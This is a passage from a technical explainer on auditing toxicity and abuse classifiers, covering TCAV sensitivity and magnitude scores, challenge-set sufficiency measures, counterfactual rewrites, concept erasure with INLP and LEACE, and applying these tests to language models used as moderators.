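The formula also shows that False_Suff combines separation, which the ranking AUC measures, and calibration, meaning whether the probabilities are realistic. The five invented classifiers below each give one probability to every harmless text in a challenge set and one to every abusive text.

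| Classifier | Harmless texts | Abusive texts | False_Suff | Ranking AUC | Harmless texts flagged at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.455 | 1 | All |
| B | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.455 | 1 | None |
| C | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.5 | All |
| D | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.5 | None |
| E | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 | None |

Classifier A would separate the two kinds of text without error at a threshold of 0.95. Yet its False_Suff is almost as bad as that of C, which cannot tell them apart. Subtracting 3.4 from all of A's logits would change its probabilities to 0.23 and 0.77 and lower its False_Suff to 0.23, without changing how it ranks the texts.

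Classifier D is a more serious problem for the measure. It never flags the concept, which is the opposite of treating it as sufficient, but it gets the same value as C, so a tester who sees only the value 0.50 cannot tell them apart. Nejadgholi and colleagues could rule out behavior like D's because they also plotted the probabilities, which showed that all three of their classifiers flagged most of the texts of both kinds over a wide range of thresholds.

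In practice, a classifier can separate two classes well and still be poorly calibrated. In the 2024 audit by Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective had an AUC of 0.83 on ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of implicit hate speech, but an accuracy of only 62%. It flagged just 1% of the harmless texts but missed 75% of the hateful ones, so a lower threshold would probably have helped.

Nejadgholi and colleagues reasonably argue for penalising classifier A anyway, because finding the right threshold takes labelled data and can be costly. Another reason is that a platform usually applies one threshold to all comments, so raising it to 0.95 to protect denouncements would let through a politely worded insult that scores 0.80. Even so, it is better to separately report the mean probability for each kind of text, the ranking AUC, and the share of harmless texts flagged at the platform's own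 threshold. Comparing that share with the share for similar harmless texts without the concept would show how much of it is due to the concept.

### Adding the size of the effect

A challenge set needs labelled texts for every new concept. Nejadgholi and colleagues wanted a measure that needs only a word list, so they added a magnitude score to the usual TCAV score, which they call TCAV_dir because it counts only the direction of each effect:

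TCAV_mag = (sum of the positive sensitivities) / (number of test inputs)

The five zebra photographs in the earlier toy example have a direction score of 0.8 and a magnitude score of (2.0 + 0.2 + 1.0 + 0.4)/5 = 0.72. The sum leaves out the fifth sensitivity because it is negative.

To represent the concept of describing a protected group with disgust or anger, the researchers put the emotion words they had filtered from the lexicon into sentences about HateCheck's seven groups. They trained each CAV to separate 50 of these sentences from 200 random sentences, and computed sensitivities on 2,000 tweets. The table gives averages over the CAVs, with standard deviations in brackets.

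| Score | Civil | Jigsaw | TweetEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction, concept | 0.67 (0.05) | 1 (0) | 1 (0) |
| Direction, random | 0.5 (0.4) | 0.7 (0.4) | 0.7 (0.4) |
| Magnitude, concept | 0.05 (0.03) | 0.04 (0.01) | 0.15 (0.03) |
| Magnitude, random | 0.00 (0.01) | 0.05 (0.05) | 0.01 (0.01) |

Nejadgholi and colleagues conclude that the Jigsaw and TweetEval classifiers both associate the concept with abuse, but that the concept overrides the context only in TweetEval. Civil's direction score did not differ significantly from the random one, although its magnitude score did.

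The random baselines vary so widely that a score of 1 from a single CAV would mean very little. The concept stands out from them in Jigsaw and TweetEval because every one of its CAVs scored 1. Civil's scores for the concept also varied far less than its random ones, which a comparison of averages doesn't show. The random average of 0.7 is odd, since it should be about 0.5. The two sets of random texts may have come from different sources, or there may have been too few independent runs.

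Another weakness of the magnitude score is that it drops negative sensitivities, so random variation cannot cancel out. If the sensitivities to a meaningless direction are normally distributed around 0 with standard deviation *σ*, the expected magnitude score is about 0.4*σ*. This may be why Jigsaw's random directions scored 0.05, slightly more than the concept. An average that included the negative values would be close to 0 for random directions.

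### Whether the scores can replace a challenge set

The researchers argue that the TCAV scores lead to similar conclusions and are preferable because they don't require a curated challenge set. They tested this further with four emotions and with groups that HateCheck does not cover, such as doctors, teachers and Canadians. For each emotion, they wrote five abusive and five harmless templates and filled each one with eight groups, making 40 abusive and 40 harmless texts. For sadness, one harmless template was "[Group] were crushed by the injustice" and one abusive template was "[Group] are known for being pathetic".

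| Measure | Classifier | Disgust | Anger | Sadness | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False_Suff | Civil | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| False_Suff | Jigsaw | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| False_Suff | TweetEval | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| TCAV_mag | Civil | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| TCAV_mag | Jigsaw | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| TCAV_mag | TweetEval | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

Both measures rank TweetEval last for all four emotions. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because two unrelated measures would agree on the worst of three classifiers a third of the time. The results for the four emotions also aren't independent, since anything that inflates TweetEval's gradients would inflate all its scores.

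Beyond that, the measures give different results. For all four emotions, Jigsaw is the best classifier by False_Suff, while Civil is the best by TCAV_mag. For anger, Civil and TweetEval have False_Suff scores of 0.35 and 0.36, but TCAV_mag scores of 0.02 and 0.17. The measures also rank the emotions differently. Disgust has the highest TCAV_mag in both Civil and Jigsaw, but the lowest False_Suff.

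It isn't clear which measure is wrong about anger. Civil's value of 0.35 means a gap of 0.30 between the mean probabilities. Civil could produce this gap by flagging harmless anger or by missing abuse such as "All doctors are abhorrent". If it misses abuse, the low magnitude score would be right. The mean probability for each kind of text would show which explanation is correct.

The challenge set has its own flaw, because its abusive and harmless texts use different emotion words. A classifier can tell the texts apart by words such as "pathetic" and "crushed", without using the context. A stricter set would use the same word in both kinds of text, as in "Doctors are disgusting" and "The way patients treat doctors is disgusting".

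A deeper reason to doubt that the magnitude score can replace a challenge set is that sufficiency depends on the logit's value in each context, which the slope alone does not determine. Suppose *N* is the strength of negative emotion in a comment, and two classifiers compute the logit as −1 + 2*N*, but the second also subtracts 5 if the comment is a denouncement. At *N* = 1, both give an ordinary insult a probability of 0.73. The first also gives a denouncement 0.73, but the second gives it 0.02. Only the first ignores the context, yet the logit rises by 2 per unit of *N* in both, so their magnitude scores are the same. A third classifier with a logit of −4 + 3*N* has a higher magnitude score than either, but gives the ordinary insult a probability of only 0.27 and doesn't flag it at a threshold of 0.5.

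Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili trained an image classifier on pictures of dogs with the caption "dog" and pictures of cats with the caption "cat", then tested it on all four combinations of picture and caption. At one layer, the sensitivity of the class "dog" to the caption "cat" was positive for every image. This would give a direction score of 1, even though no dog picture in training had that caption.

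Their own method trains a copy of the network's later layers to detect the concept, then compares the probabilities of the concept and the class on unlabelled inputs. If the concept is sufficient for the class, no input has a high probability for the concept and a low one for the class. In the caption experiment, this method correctly found that the caption "cat" was incompatible with the class "dog". A tester could apply it to comments without labelling their toxicity, but some of the comments would have to use the concept harmlessly, because even a good classifier would flag them all if they were all abusive.

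### Comparing magnitudes between models

The magnitude score is meant for comparing classifiers, but it depends on the scale of each model's activations. Suppose a developer multiplies all of a classifier's activations at the chosen layer by 10 and divides the weights applied to them by 10. Every prediction stays the same. But a CAV of length 1 is now ten times smaller relative to the activations, so a magnitude score of 0.15 becomes 0.015.

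Logits have the same problem. Doubling every logit changes no decision at a threshold of 0.5, but it doubles every sensitivity. Training can produce such differences in scale. Civil learned to predict the share of annotators who chose a label, which often calls for moderate probabilities, whereas training on yes-or-no labels favors logits that are further apart. This may explain part of the difference between Civil and TweetEval. Some classifiers have separate logits for "abusive" and "harmless" and compute the probability from the difference between them, so the sensitivity of one logit may capture only about half of the effect.

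Two changes would make the comparison fairer. The first is to use an unscaled difference of means as the CAV, so that the step grows with the activations and their scale cancels out. The second is to divide the sensitivity by the gap between the mean logits of abusive and harmless comments from a shared set, which removes the scale of the logits. If a concept raises the logit by 1.5 and the gap is 6, the result is 0.25, so the concept alone covers a quarter of the distance from a typical harmless comment to a typical abusive one.

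### What the researchers advise against

Nejadgholi and colleagues warn against using their scores as absolute measures of a single classifier. They intend the scores only for comparing classifiers, and only for a concept that the tester already knows to be important and likely to be over-represented among the abusive training examples. A classifier can still have faults even if the test finds no false relationship. They also call their challenge sets simple and recommend building better ones from real posts, with labels for both the concept and abuse.

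Their summary of the results is more favourable than the data justify. They conclude from the low magnitude scores that the best classifiers did not over-rely on negative emotion, but they had also found that all three classifiers treated the concept as highly sufficient on the HateCheck sentences.

They also leave the writer's own negative emotions for future work. Both of their concepts describe other people, as in "They are disgusting", so they did not test how the classifiers handle sentences like "I felt disgusted by how they treated me".

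## Confirming a result by rewriting texts or removing the concept

A positive sensitivity means that the toxicity logit would rise if the activation moved slightly along the CAV. Someone who complains about a classifier usually wants to know whether the comment would have scored lower if it had been written in a less negative tone, and even an exact gradient can give the wrong answer to that question.

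One reason is that the step may lead to an activation that no text produces. Suppose two numbers in the representation both track negative sentiment and are always equal in real comments. Suppose also that the logit is three times the first number minus twice the second. A more negative tone raises both numbers by 1, which raises the logit by 1. Raising only the first would add 3 to the logit, and raising only the second would subtract 2, but no real comment changes one number without the other. If noise in a small example set makes the CAV give more weight to one of the numbers, the sensitivity will have the wrong size or even the wrong sign.

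The direction may also encode a correlated concept. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) give the example of a bird classifier in which "has red plumage" is active for every cardinal, although the classifier actually recognises the bird by its crest. To address this, they attach new concept layers and a new output layer to a frozen network, and train these so that each concept has its own separate effect. They tested the method on aircraft control, a driving game and bird photographs. However, the measured effects are those of the new layers, not of the classifier that a platform already runs. To learn about that classifier, an auditor has to change the text or remove the concept from the existing activations.

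### Encoding, use and unequal use

A classifier can encode a concept without using it, or use it in the same way for every group. An audit therefore needs separate evidence of encoding, use, and differences in use between groups. A study of automated marking for spoken English tests is a useful model for audits of text classifiers because it measured encoding and influence separately.

*Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (Labroo, Qian and Knill, 2026) examines two systems that predict a learner's score from 0 to 6. One uses BERT and takes only a transcript as input. The other uses Whisper, a speech recognition model, and also takes the recording as input. The concepts included gender, first language and proficiency. To measure encoding, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the activations and averaged its accuracy for speakers with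 and without the attribute, so chance is 50%. To measure influence, they computed the cosine distance between the CAV and the gradient of the score. A distance of 1 means the concept has no influence, a lower value means it raises the score, and a higher value means it lowers the score.

| System and layer | Concept | Encoding | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, 2,048 numbers | Female | 85.0% | 1.02 |
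| Whisper, 2,048 numbers | Dutch speaker | 88.5% | 0.96 |
| Whisper, 2,048 numbers | At least elementary level | 91.8% | 0.83 |
| BERT, 20 numbers | Female | 51.8% | 1.11 |
| BERT, 20 numbers | Dutch speaker | 65.6% | 0.52 |
| BERT, 20 numbers | At least elementary level | 87.4% | 0.46 |

A speaker's gender can be detected quite reliably from Whisper's activations, but it hardly affects the score. The Dutch direction in BERT is much harder to detect, yet it aligns closely with the score. An auditor who measured only how well each concept is encoded would therefore have worried about Whisper rather than BERT.

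The Dutch result is still not evidence of unfairness. Human examiners gave Dutch speakers 0.82 points more than other speakers on average, so the CAV may point towards better English. Building the CAV from Dutch and non-Dutch speakers with the same human score would help separate the effect of being a Dutch speaker from that of writing better English.

The distances are also hard to compare between layers. In a layer of *d* numbers, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 1/√*d*, which is 0.22 for 20 numbers and 0.02 for 2,048. By this rough measure, the two Dutch results are each about two standard deviations from 1, although 0.52 looks far more alarming than 0.96. BERT's value of 1.11 for gender is half a standard deviation from 1, and its CAV performs barely better than chance.

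Labroo and colleagues also looked for concept directions with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. This made the concepts easier to detect, but BERT's distance for Dutch rose from 0.52 to 0.92. The estimate of influence therefore depends heavily on how the tester finds the direction. The estimate is also still a gradient, and they did not change what a speaker said to see whether the score changed.

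### Measuring the effect of a rewrite

The causal concept effect, which Goyal and colleagues defined in 2019, is the average change in a classifier's score when someone changes a concept from *c* to *c*′:

CaCE = E[*f*(*X*) | do(*C* = *c*′)] − E[*f*(*X*) | do(*C* = *c*)]

Here *f* gives the score, *X* is the text and *C* is the concept. The "do" means that someone sets the concept, as in an experiment, rather than picking out texts that already have it. Comparing existing negative and neutral comments would mix the effects of negativity and swearing, because the negative ones also contain more swearing. For a single comment, the effect is the score of a rewritten version minus the score of the original. The average over many pairs estimates the CaCE.

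Nejadgholi and colleagues ran a rough version of this experiment when they added short negative sentences to tweets. An added sentence changes the length and subject of a tweet as well as its tone, while a matched rewrite changes only the concept, as far as the writer can manage.

For *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers rewrote 2,299 restaurant reviews in this way, changing what each one said about the food, service, ambiance or noise to make it positive, negative or absent. The originals and rewrites together came to 15,089 texts. Five workers then labelled each text, and the majority label matched the goal of the edit 99% of the time.

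The rewrites directly measure what a classifier uses. A BERT model that predicted star ratings raised its prediction by 1.90 stars on average when a rewrite changed the food from bad to good, and by 0.75 stars when it changed the noise from bad to good. Human raters raised their ratings by 1.84 and 0.72 stars for the same changes.

Abraham and colleagues then checked whether explanation methods could predict these effects without seeing the rewrites. They compared the predicted and actual changes across the five ratings by cosine distance, where 0 means the right direction and 1 means no relation:

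| Method | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling another review with the desired content | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| INLP, which removes the concept from the activation | 0.59 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Comparing average scores with and without the change | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| TCAV sensitivities | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| ConceptSHAP, which divides credit among CAVs | 1.11 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Random guess | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

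TCAV did no better than guessing, but this is weaker evidence against it than it seems. Each CAV was trained to separate reviews that mention the food from reviews that don't, so its direction means roughly "talks about food", whether the food is good or bad. The method also had no input specifying which change to predict. If it produces the same estimate for "bad to good" as for "good to bad", and its distance from the first effect is 1 − *k*, then its distance from the second is 1 + *k*, and the average is exactly 1 however well the CAV represents food.

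INLP was not given the intended change either, but its prediction depends on the starting text. Removing the food lowers the rating of a glowing review and raises the rating of a scathing one. A fairer test of TCAV would use a CAV that points from praise of the food to criticism of it, which is closer to how a tester would study sentiment. The benchmark does not show how well TCAV would do with such a CAV, but it does show that a tester can't treat a sensitivity as the effect of a rewrite without checking.

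Human rewrites also have faults. Two workers edited the ambiance in the same review. One wrote "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and the other "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The second worker was supposed to leave the ambiance unknown but replaced it with general enthusiasm, and the overall rating went from 1 to 5. The dataset contains 176 pairs of edits of the same review with the same goal. Most pairs differ by at most one star, so some noise comes from word choice alone.

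### Rewrites by language models

A language model can rewrite texts much faster than people can. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) prompted one to change a single concept and leave related concepts alone. They found this very effective, but it takes a lot of computation to do for every explanation. Their alternative, matching, uses an existing text that resembles the original but has the desired concept, and is up to 1,000 times faster. *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals* (2024) tested several models and found that their rewrites were fluent but tended to change more than necessary.

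*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark, casts more doubt on generated rewrites. It uses a written causal model for each of three tasks: predicting workplace violence against nurses, diagnosing a disease and screening CVs. In the CV model, for example, gender affects education and work experience, which affect the candidate's quality. GPT-4o wrote a text from each set of concept values, guided by a fixed persona and template. To produce the matched version, the researchers changed one concept, used the causal model to update everything that depended on it, and had GPT-4o write the text again with the same persona and template.

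They scored explanations by order-faithfulness, the share of comparisons in which a method correctly identifies the larger of two effects. Guessing would score about 0.5. The table gives the scores for effects on single texts and for rankings of whole concepts.

| Method | Single texts | Ranking, violence | Ranking, disease | Ranking, CVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching with a fine-tuned model | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
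| Rewrites by a language model | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Removal with LEACE (disease data only) | 0.46 | – | 0.62 | – |
| ConceptSHAP with CAVs | – | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

The last two rows cover three of the five classifiers, because both methods need access to activations. The CAV-based method ranked concepts worse than guessing on all three tasks. But like *CEBaB*, the benchmark did not test the ordinary TCAV score.

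Toker and colleagues attribute the weak result for generated rewrites to the texts each benchmark uses as correct answers. *CEBaB* uses human edits, which language models imitate well. *LIBERTy* uses texts in which changing the candidate's gender may also have changed their education, under rules that the rewriting model was not given.

A fairness test should usually change only the concept being tested. To learn how a toxicity classifier uses sentiment, a tester should keep everything else in the comment fixed, including things that tend to go with a negative tone in real life. The low scores in *LIBERTy* are therefore less worrying here than they look, but they are a good reason to decide in advance which other concepts may change and to have people check the rewrites.

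### Rewriting across groups

To test for unequal use, the tester needs four versions of each comment, combining two tones with two groups. The logits for one comment might be:

| Tone | About commuters | About Muslims |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | −1.0 | 1.5 |
| Neutral | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Effect of the tone | 1.0 | 2.5 |

Tone adds 1.5 more to the logit when the comment is about Muslims, so the classifier uses tone unequally. The neutral row also shows an identity offset of 1.0. The subtraction is the same as in the template test, but this test uses sentences that people actually write. It requires only the classifier's scores, so an outsider could run it on a commercial service.

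The number of comments needed depends on how much the gap between the two effects varies from comment to comment. If its standard deviation is 1.5, about 100 comments are enough to estimate the average gap to within 0.3, with 95% confidence. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses rewrites to check language models' explanations of their own answers, and reports each effect with a 90% credible interval. A fairness test should report a similar range.

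Raters should check that the tone changed by the same amount for both groups. A language model might soften a comment about Muslims more than the same comment about commuters, which would make the classifier look biased when the difference comes from the rewriting. Some comments, such as one about fasting during Ramadan, make no sense when the group is swapped. The tester can still rewrite their tone and compare the average effect with the average for other groups, but differences in topic may explain part of the gap.

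### Removing the concept from the activations

Instead of changing the text, the tester can delete the concept from the classifier's activations and run the remaining layers. If the score doesn't change, the classifier probably wasn't using what the tester deleted. This method suits concepts that are hard to change by rewriting, such as sarcasm, but the tester has to be able to edit the activations.

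Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to detect the concept from the activations, and scale its weights to a direction *u* of length 1.
2. Replace every activation *r* with *r* − (*r* · *u*)*u*. This projection removes the part of *r* that lies along *u*.
3. Train a new linear classifier on the result, and repeat until none does better than chance.

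In the *CEBaB* experiments, detection fell to chance after four or five rounds, and the researchers ran ten.

The earlier toy representation of two numbers, *p* and *q*, shows what can go wrong. Longer comments raise both numbers equally, negative sentiment adds 1 to *p*, and the logit is *p* + 2*q*. Suppose a negative comment is at (3, 2) and a neutral one of the same length is at (2, 2). A linear classifier detects sentiment perfectly from *p* − *q*, so *u* is (0.71, −0.71). For the negative comment, *r* · *u* is 0.71, and subtracting 0.71*u* = (0.5, −0.5) moves it to (2.5, 2.5). The neutral comment does not move.

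| Stage | Negative comment | Neutral comment | Logits | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | (3, 2) | (2, 2) | 7 and 6 | 1 |
| INLP, first round | (2.5, 2.5) | (2, 2) | 7.5 and 6 | 1.5 |
| INLP, second round | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| LEACE | (2.5, 2) | (2.5, 2) | 6.5 and 6.5 | 0 |

After one round, the effect of sentiment on the logit has grown. Negative comments still have slightly higher numbers on average, so a second classifier can still detect some sentiment. Removing the direction it uses leaves nothing, so the original classifier loses the comment's length as well as its sentiment. A real activation has hundreds of numbers, so ten rounds do much less damage, but they still remove other information along with the concept.

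LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, avoids much of this by accounting for how the numbers vary together. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, projects out the direction that correlates with the concept label, and undoes the rescaling. Afterwards, texts with and without the concept have the same average activation, so no linear classifier can detect the concept better than chance. Among all linear edits that achieve this, LEACE changes the activations least. In the toy example with equal numbers of negative and neutral texts, it replaces each comment's sentiment with the average and leaves the length unchanged.

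In 2021, Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which tests whether a model uses a property by removing it. They deleted a property from a language model's activations with INLP and measured how much worse the model did at its task. To check that the drop came from losing that property, they also deleted the same number of random directions, and in a separate control they gave the model the deleted property back. They found that how easily a linear classifier could detect a property was a poor guide to how much the model relied on it. Labroo and colleagues later found something similar for speech.

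A tester also has to choose how to measure the change. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) lists three common measures: the shift in accuracy, the share of labels that flip, and the total variation distance, which for a yes-or-no label is the absolute change in probability. The flip rate alone can mislead, because a drop from 0.52 to 0.48 flips the label at a threshold of 0.5, while a drop from 0.99 to 0.60 doesn't. For comparing groups, the change in logit is better than the flip rate or the change in probability, for the same reasons as with rewrites.

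### Why removal is hard to interpret

Applying LEACE just before a linear head provides no independent confirmation. Texts with and without the concept then have the same average activation and therefore the same average logit, so the gap between the two averages falls to 0 whatever the classifier was doing. The size of the fall is the original gap, which includes the effect of everything else that differed between the two sets of texts, such as swearing. Removal is more informative at an earlier layer, but the tester needs to edit the activations of every token there, because later layers could otherwise restore the concept to the CLS token from the other tokens.

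A concept can also survive removal in a nonlinear form. Suppose negative comments lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and neutral ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE leaves them unchanged, but a head with a hidden layer can still tell them apart by checking whether the two numbers have the same sign. If removal has no effect, the tester should train a small neural network to detect the concept in the edited activations before concluding that the classifier doesn't use the concept.

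Editing activations may also produce ones that no text would produce, which is the problem removal was supposed to solve. Abraham and colleagues warn that interventions on activations easily create implausible states. In their results, INLP was among the best methods for BERT but no better than guessing for GPT-2, which suggests that success with one network doesn't carry over to another.

When comparing groups, the tester should also check separately for each group that the concept is no longer detectable. If the classifier encodes sentiment somewhat differently in comments about Muslims, a projection learned mostly from other comments will remove less of it from the ones about Muslims.

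### Whether Concept Gradient is more causal

In their 2025 study of toxicity detection, Garg and colleagues describe Concept Gradient as giving a "more causal" interpretation than earlier gradient methods. They trained a RoBERTa classifier on 36,000 news comments, half of them toxic, and it classified 97.7% of 10,000 test comments correctly. For the concept network, which covered five concepts including insult and threat, they retrained only the last layer of the copied classifier. They then compared Concept Gradient with ordinary CAV sensitivities. The signs make sense if each score refers to the logit for the comment's true label:

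| Concept and method | Harmless, correct | Harmless, flagged | Toxic, correct | Toxic, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult, Concept Gradient | −0.116 | −0.038 | 0.091 | 0.066 |
| Insult, CAV | −0.068 | −0.011 | 0.079 | 0.064 |
| Obscene, Concept Gradient | −0.143 | −0.030 | 0.046 | 0.059 |
| Obscene, CAV | −0.073 | 0.016 | 0.048 | 0.065 |

Concept Gradient had the expected sign in all 20 combinations of concept and outcome, and the CAVs had it in 18. Both exceptions were for the 71 harmless comments that the classifier flagged, where the CAVs implied that obscene or sexually explicit content would make a comment look less toxic. The researchers attribute this to the CAV method, which assumes that a concept is a straight direction. They may be right, but an expected sign only makes an explanation plausible. They didn't rewrite the comments or remove a concept to test which method predicted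 the change in the logit, so the study doesn't support the claim that Concept Gradient is more causal.

The objections to CAVs also apply to Concept Gradient, including the problem of correlated concepts. In the training set, 17,741 comments were labeled insults and 18,000 were toxic, so the insult concept may be close to toxicity. The concept network also missed about half of the threats and identity attacks, so its gradients for those concepts are doubtful.

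The scores also don't fit very well with Garg and colleagues' main hypothesis that errors come from giving some concepts too much weight. In eight of ten comparisons, the average Concept Gradient score was closer to zero for misclassified comments than for correctly classified ones. Positive and negative scores may have cancelled out in these averages. The paper defines its measure as an average of absolute values, but the table contains negative numbers, so the reported scores must be a different measure.

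The study's one real intervention was on the training data. The researchers listed words that seemed to cause errors, generated 1,000 toxic sentences without them, and retrained a smaller version of the classifier. On 200 comments from another source, false alarms rose from 9 to 15 and missed toxic comments stayed at 9. Because retraining changes the classifier rather than the comments, this test can't show whether the original scores were right. A better check would be to rewrite a few hundred obscene comments without the obscenity, measure how the classifier's output changes, and see which method's scores come closer to those changes.

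### What to conclude when tests disagree

| Test | Claim it supports | Access | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on activations | The layer encodes the concept | Activations | Texts with and without the concept |
| TCAV | A small step along the CAV raises the logit | Activations and gradients | Concept examples, reference examples and test comments |
| Concept Gradient | A small step towards the concept, as a second network defines it, raises the logit | Activations, gradients and a copy of the classifier | Enough concept labels to train a network |
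| Matched rewrites | The classifier uses the concept | Scores, preferably logits | Pairs of comments that people have checked |
| Matched rewrites in four versions | The classifier uses the concept differently for two groups | Scores, preferably logits | Comments that make sense for both groups |
| INLP or LEACE | The output depends on what the tester removed from that layer | Permission to read and edit activations | Concept labels and random directions for comparison |

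Results from rewrites should usually count most, because rewrites change the text that people write. If a concept has a high TCAV score but good rewrites leave the logit unchanged, the CAV probably points towards something correlated with the concept, and comparing it with other CAVs may show what. If the rewrites change the logit but the TCAV score is unremarkable, the example texts may be poor or the concept may not follow a straight direction. A careless rewrite that also drops an insult would produce the same pattern, so it helps to reread the pairs first.

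When rewriting the texts changes the classifier's output but removing the concept does not, the concept has probably survived in another form or in other tokens. If only removal changes the output, this suggests that it also damaged other information the classifier uses, especially if removing random directions has as large an effect.

When TCAV and rewriting disagree about groups, the cause is often simpler. If TCAV scores differ sharply between comments about Muslims and comments about commuters, but rewriting the tone changes the logit equally for both, the likely cause is an identity offset.

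## Testing language models used as classifiers

A platform that uses a large language model as its classifier writes a prompt that contains a policy and the comment, and asks the model whether the comment violates the policy. It doesn't train a classifier head. The wording of the prompt is part of the classifier, so a test result applies to one model with one prompt.

A language model that answers in words can still provide a numerical score, because it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary before it produces each token. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) audited eight language-model systems, including Google's ShieldGemma, which converts the logits for "Yes" and "No" into a probability that the text violates the policy. Anyone with access to a model's weights can compute a score this way.

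### Carrying the TCAV formula over

The tester gets the probability of "Yes" as opposed to "No" by applying the logistic function to the difference between the two logits, *z*(Yes) − *z*(No), which replaces the toxicity logit. The tester should therefore take the gradient of this difference. The gradient of the "Yes" logit alone can mislead, because a step along the CAV that raises "Yes" by 0.3 and "No" by 0.5 makes the model less likely to flag the comment.

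The activation also comes from a different place. RoBERTa's CLS token can stand at the front because every token there takes in the whole comment. Most generative models read from left to right, so only the last token of the prompt reflects everything before it, and the model computes the first word of its answer from that token. With *r* as the last token's activation at the chosen layer, the sensitivity is

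*S*(*x*) = ∇(*z*(Yes) − *z*(No))(*r*) · *v*

The TCAV score is the share of test comments for which *S*(*x*) is positive. Wenkmann and Garreau give this general form for any network that a tester can cut at a layer, but in a language model the layers above the cut also use the activations of earlier tokens. At an early layer, the tone of the comment may still be stored at the word "terrible", and a step at the last token would miss it. The tester can use a later layer, or take the same step at every token of the comment and add up the sensitivities. If the layer is very close to the output, however, the gradient hardly varies between comments, and each run again scores near 0 or 1.

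This proposed procedure combines published parts and is not an established test. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) used the same logit difference to estimate how much individual features contributed to yes-or-no hiring decisions. Models with more features related to race or gender about a quarter of the way through the network seemed to become more biased later. But the researchers had few models and many ways to run the analysis, so they drew no strong conclusion.

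### Concept directions from model-written pairs

A tester can get the direction *v* from contrast pairs, which are matched texts such as "They are terrible" and "They are tall". *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the usual method, called a difference of means. The tester records the last token's activation at one layer for both texts in each pair, subtracts one activation from the other, and averages the differences over all pairs.

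*Retrieval is Enough* uses an agent, a language model that can use software tools, for this work. The agent, called HARP, runs on GPT-4o mini and studies the activations of another model, Gemma 2 9B. To detect a given concept, it writes 25 sentences as minimal pairs, computes the difference of means, and scores a text by the largest dot product between that direction and any token's activation. The researchers tested HARP on ten concepts, including references to JSON objects in programming, and compared it with a sparse autoencoder and an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The table gives the average AUC. The hard negatives are texts on the same topic that avoid the concept.

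| Method | All negatives | Hard negatives only |
|---|---|---|
| HARP | 0.892 | 0.856 |
| Activation oracle | 0.877 | 0.756 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.704 | 0.693 |

HARP can also look for concepts that nobody has named. It searches a database of 26 million activations, each stored with its surrounding text, for the ones closest to a given activation. It then proposes a theme they share, builds a direction for it, removes that direction and searches again. A fairness tester could use this to find out what else a "negative sentiment" direction contains. But HARP uses only retrieval and linear algebra, so it can't represent a concept that the model encodes nonlinearly. The AUCs measure only how well a concept can be detected, not whether the model uses it.

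Putting model-written pairs into the moderation prompt creates a further problem, because the model may have largely determined its answer by the last token. If it would flag the negative sentences but not the neutral ones, the direction from neutral to negative will point partly towards "Yes". A positive sensitivity then mostly repeats what the model's answers to those sentences already showed. It is safer to record the pairs' activations without the moderation question, then check that the direction still separates new pairs inside the moderation prompt.

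### When the model reasons before it answers

The formula assumes that the model computes its verdict in a single pass. Many platforms will want the model to write out its reasoning first, and the verdict then depends on text that the model has sampled word by word. If *R* is a possible piece of reasoning, the probability of a "Yes" is a sum over all of them:

P(Yes | *x*) = Σ P(*R* | *x*) × P(Yes | *x*, *R*)

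A concept can affect the model's verdict by changing the reasoning it writes or by changing how it answers given that reasoning. A gradient taken at the verdict treats the reasoning as fixed, so it captures only the second effect.

Suppose a model's reasoning calls a comment either an attack or criticism. The model then answers "Yes" 99% of the time if the reasoning called it an attack, and 1% of the time if the reasoning called it criticism. The reasoning calls the comment an attack in 30% of runs when the tone is neutral and in 60% when it is negative, so the negative tone doubles the share of "Yes" answers from about 30% to about 60%. But if tone has no further effect once the reasoning is written, the sensitivity at the verdict is 0.

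Turning off the reasoning makes the test possible, but it may also change the result. In one of Karvonen and Marks's experiments, three commercial models favoured Black candidates when they answered only "Yes" or "No". The gap disappeared when the models reasoned first, and came back when the prompt also included an instruction to be highly selective. The test therefore has to use the same mode as the platform.

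But a platform might not need the reasoning. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports that a small single-pass classifier performed about as well as a much larger reasoning model on current moderation benchmarks. It also caught far more harmful text when both were limited to very few false alarms, because the reasoning model's confidence tended towards the extremes. Where the two are equally accurate, a platform has a reason to prefer the single-pass model because it can be tested.

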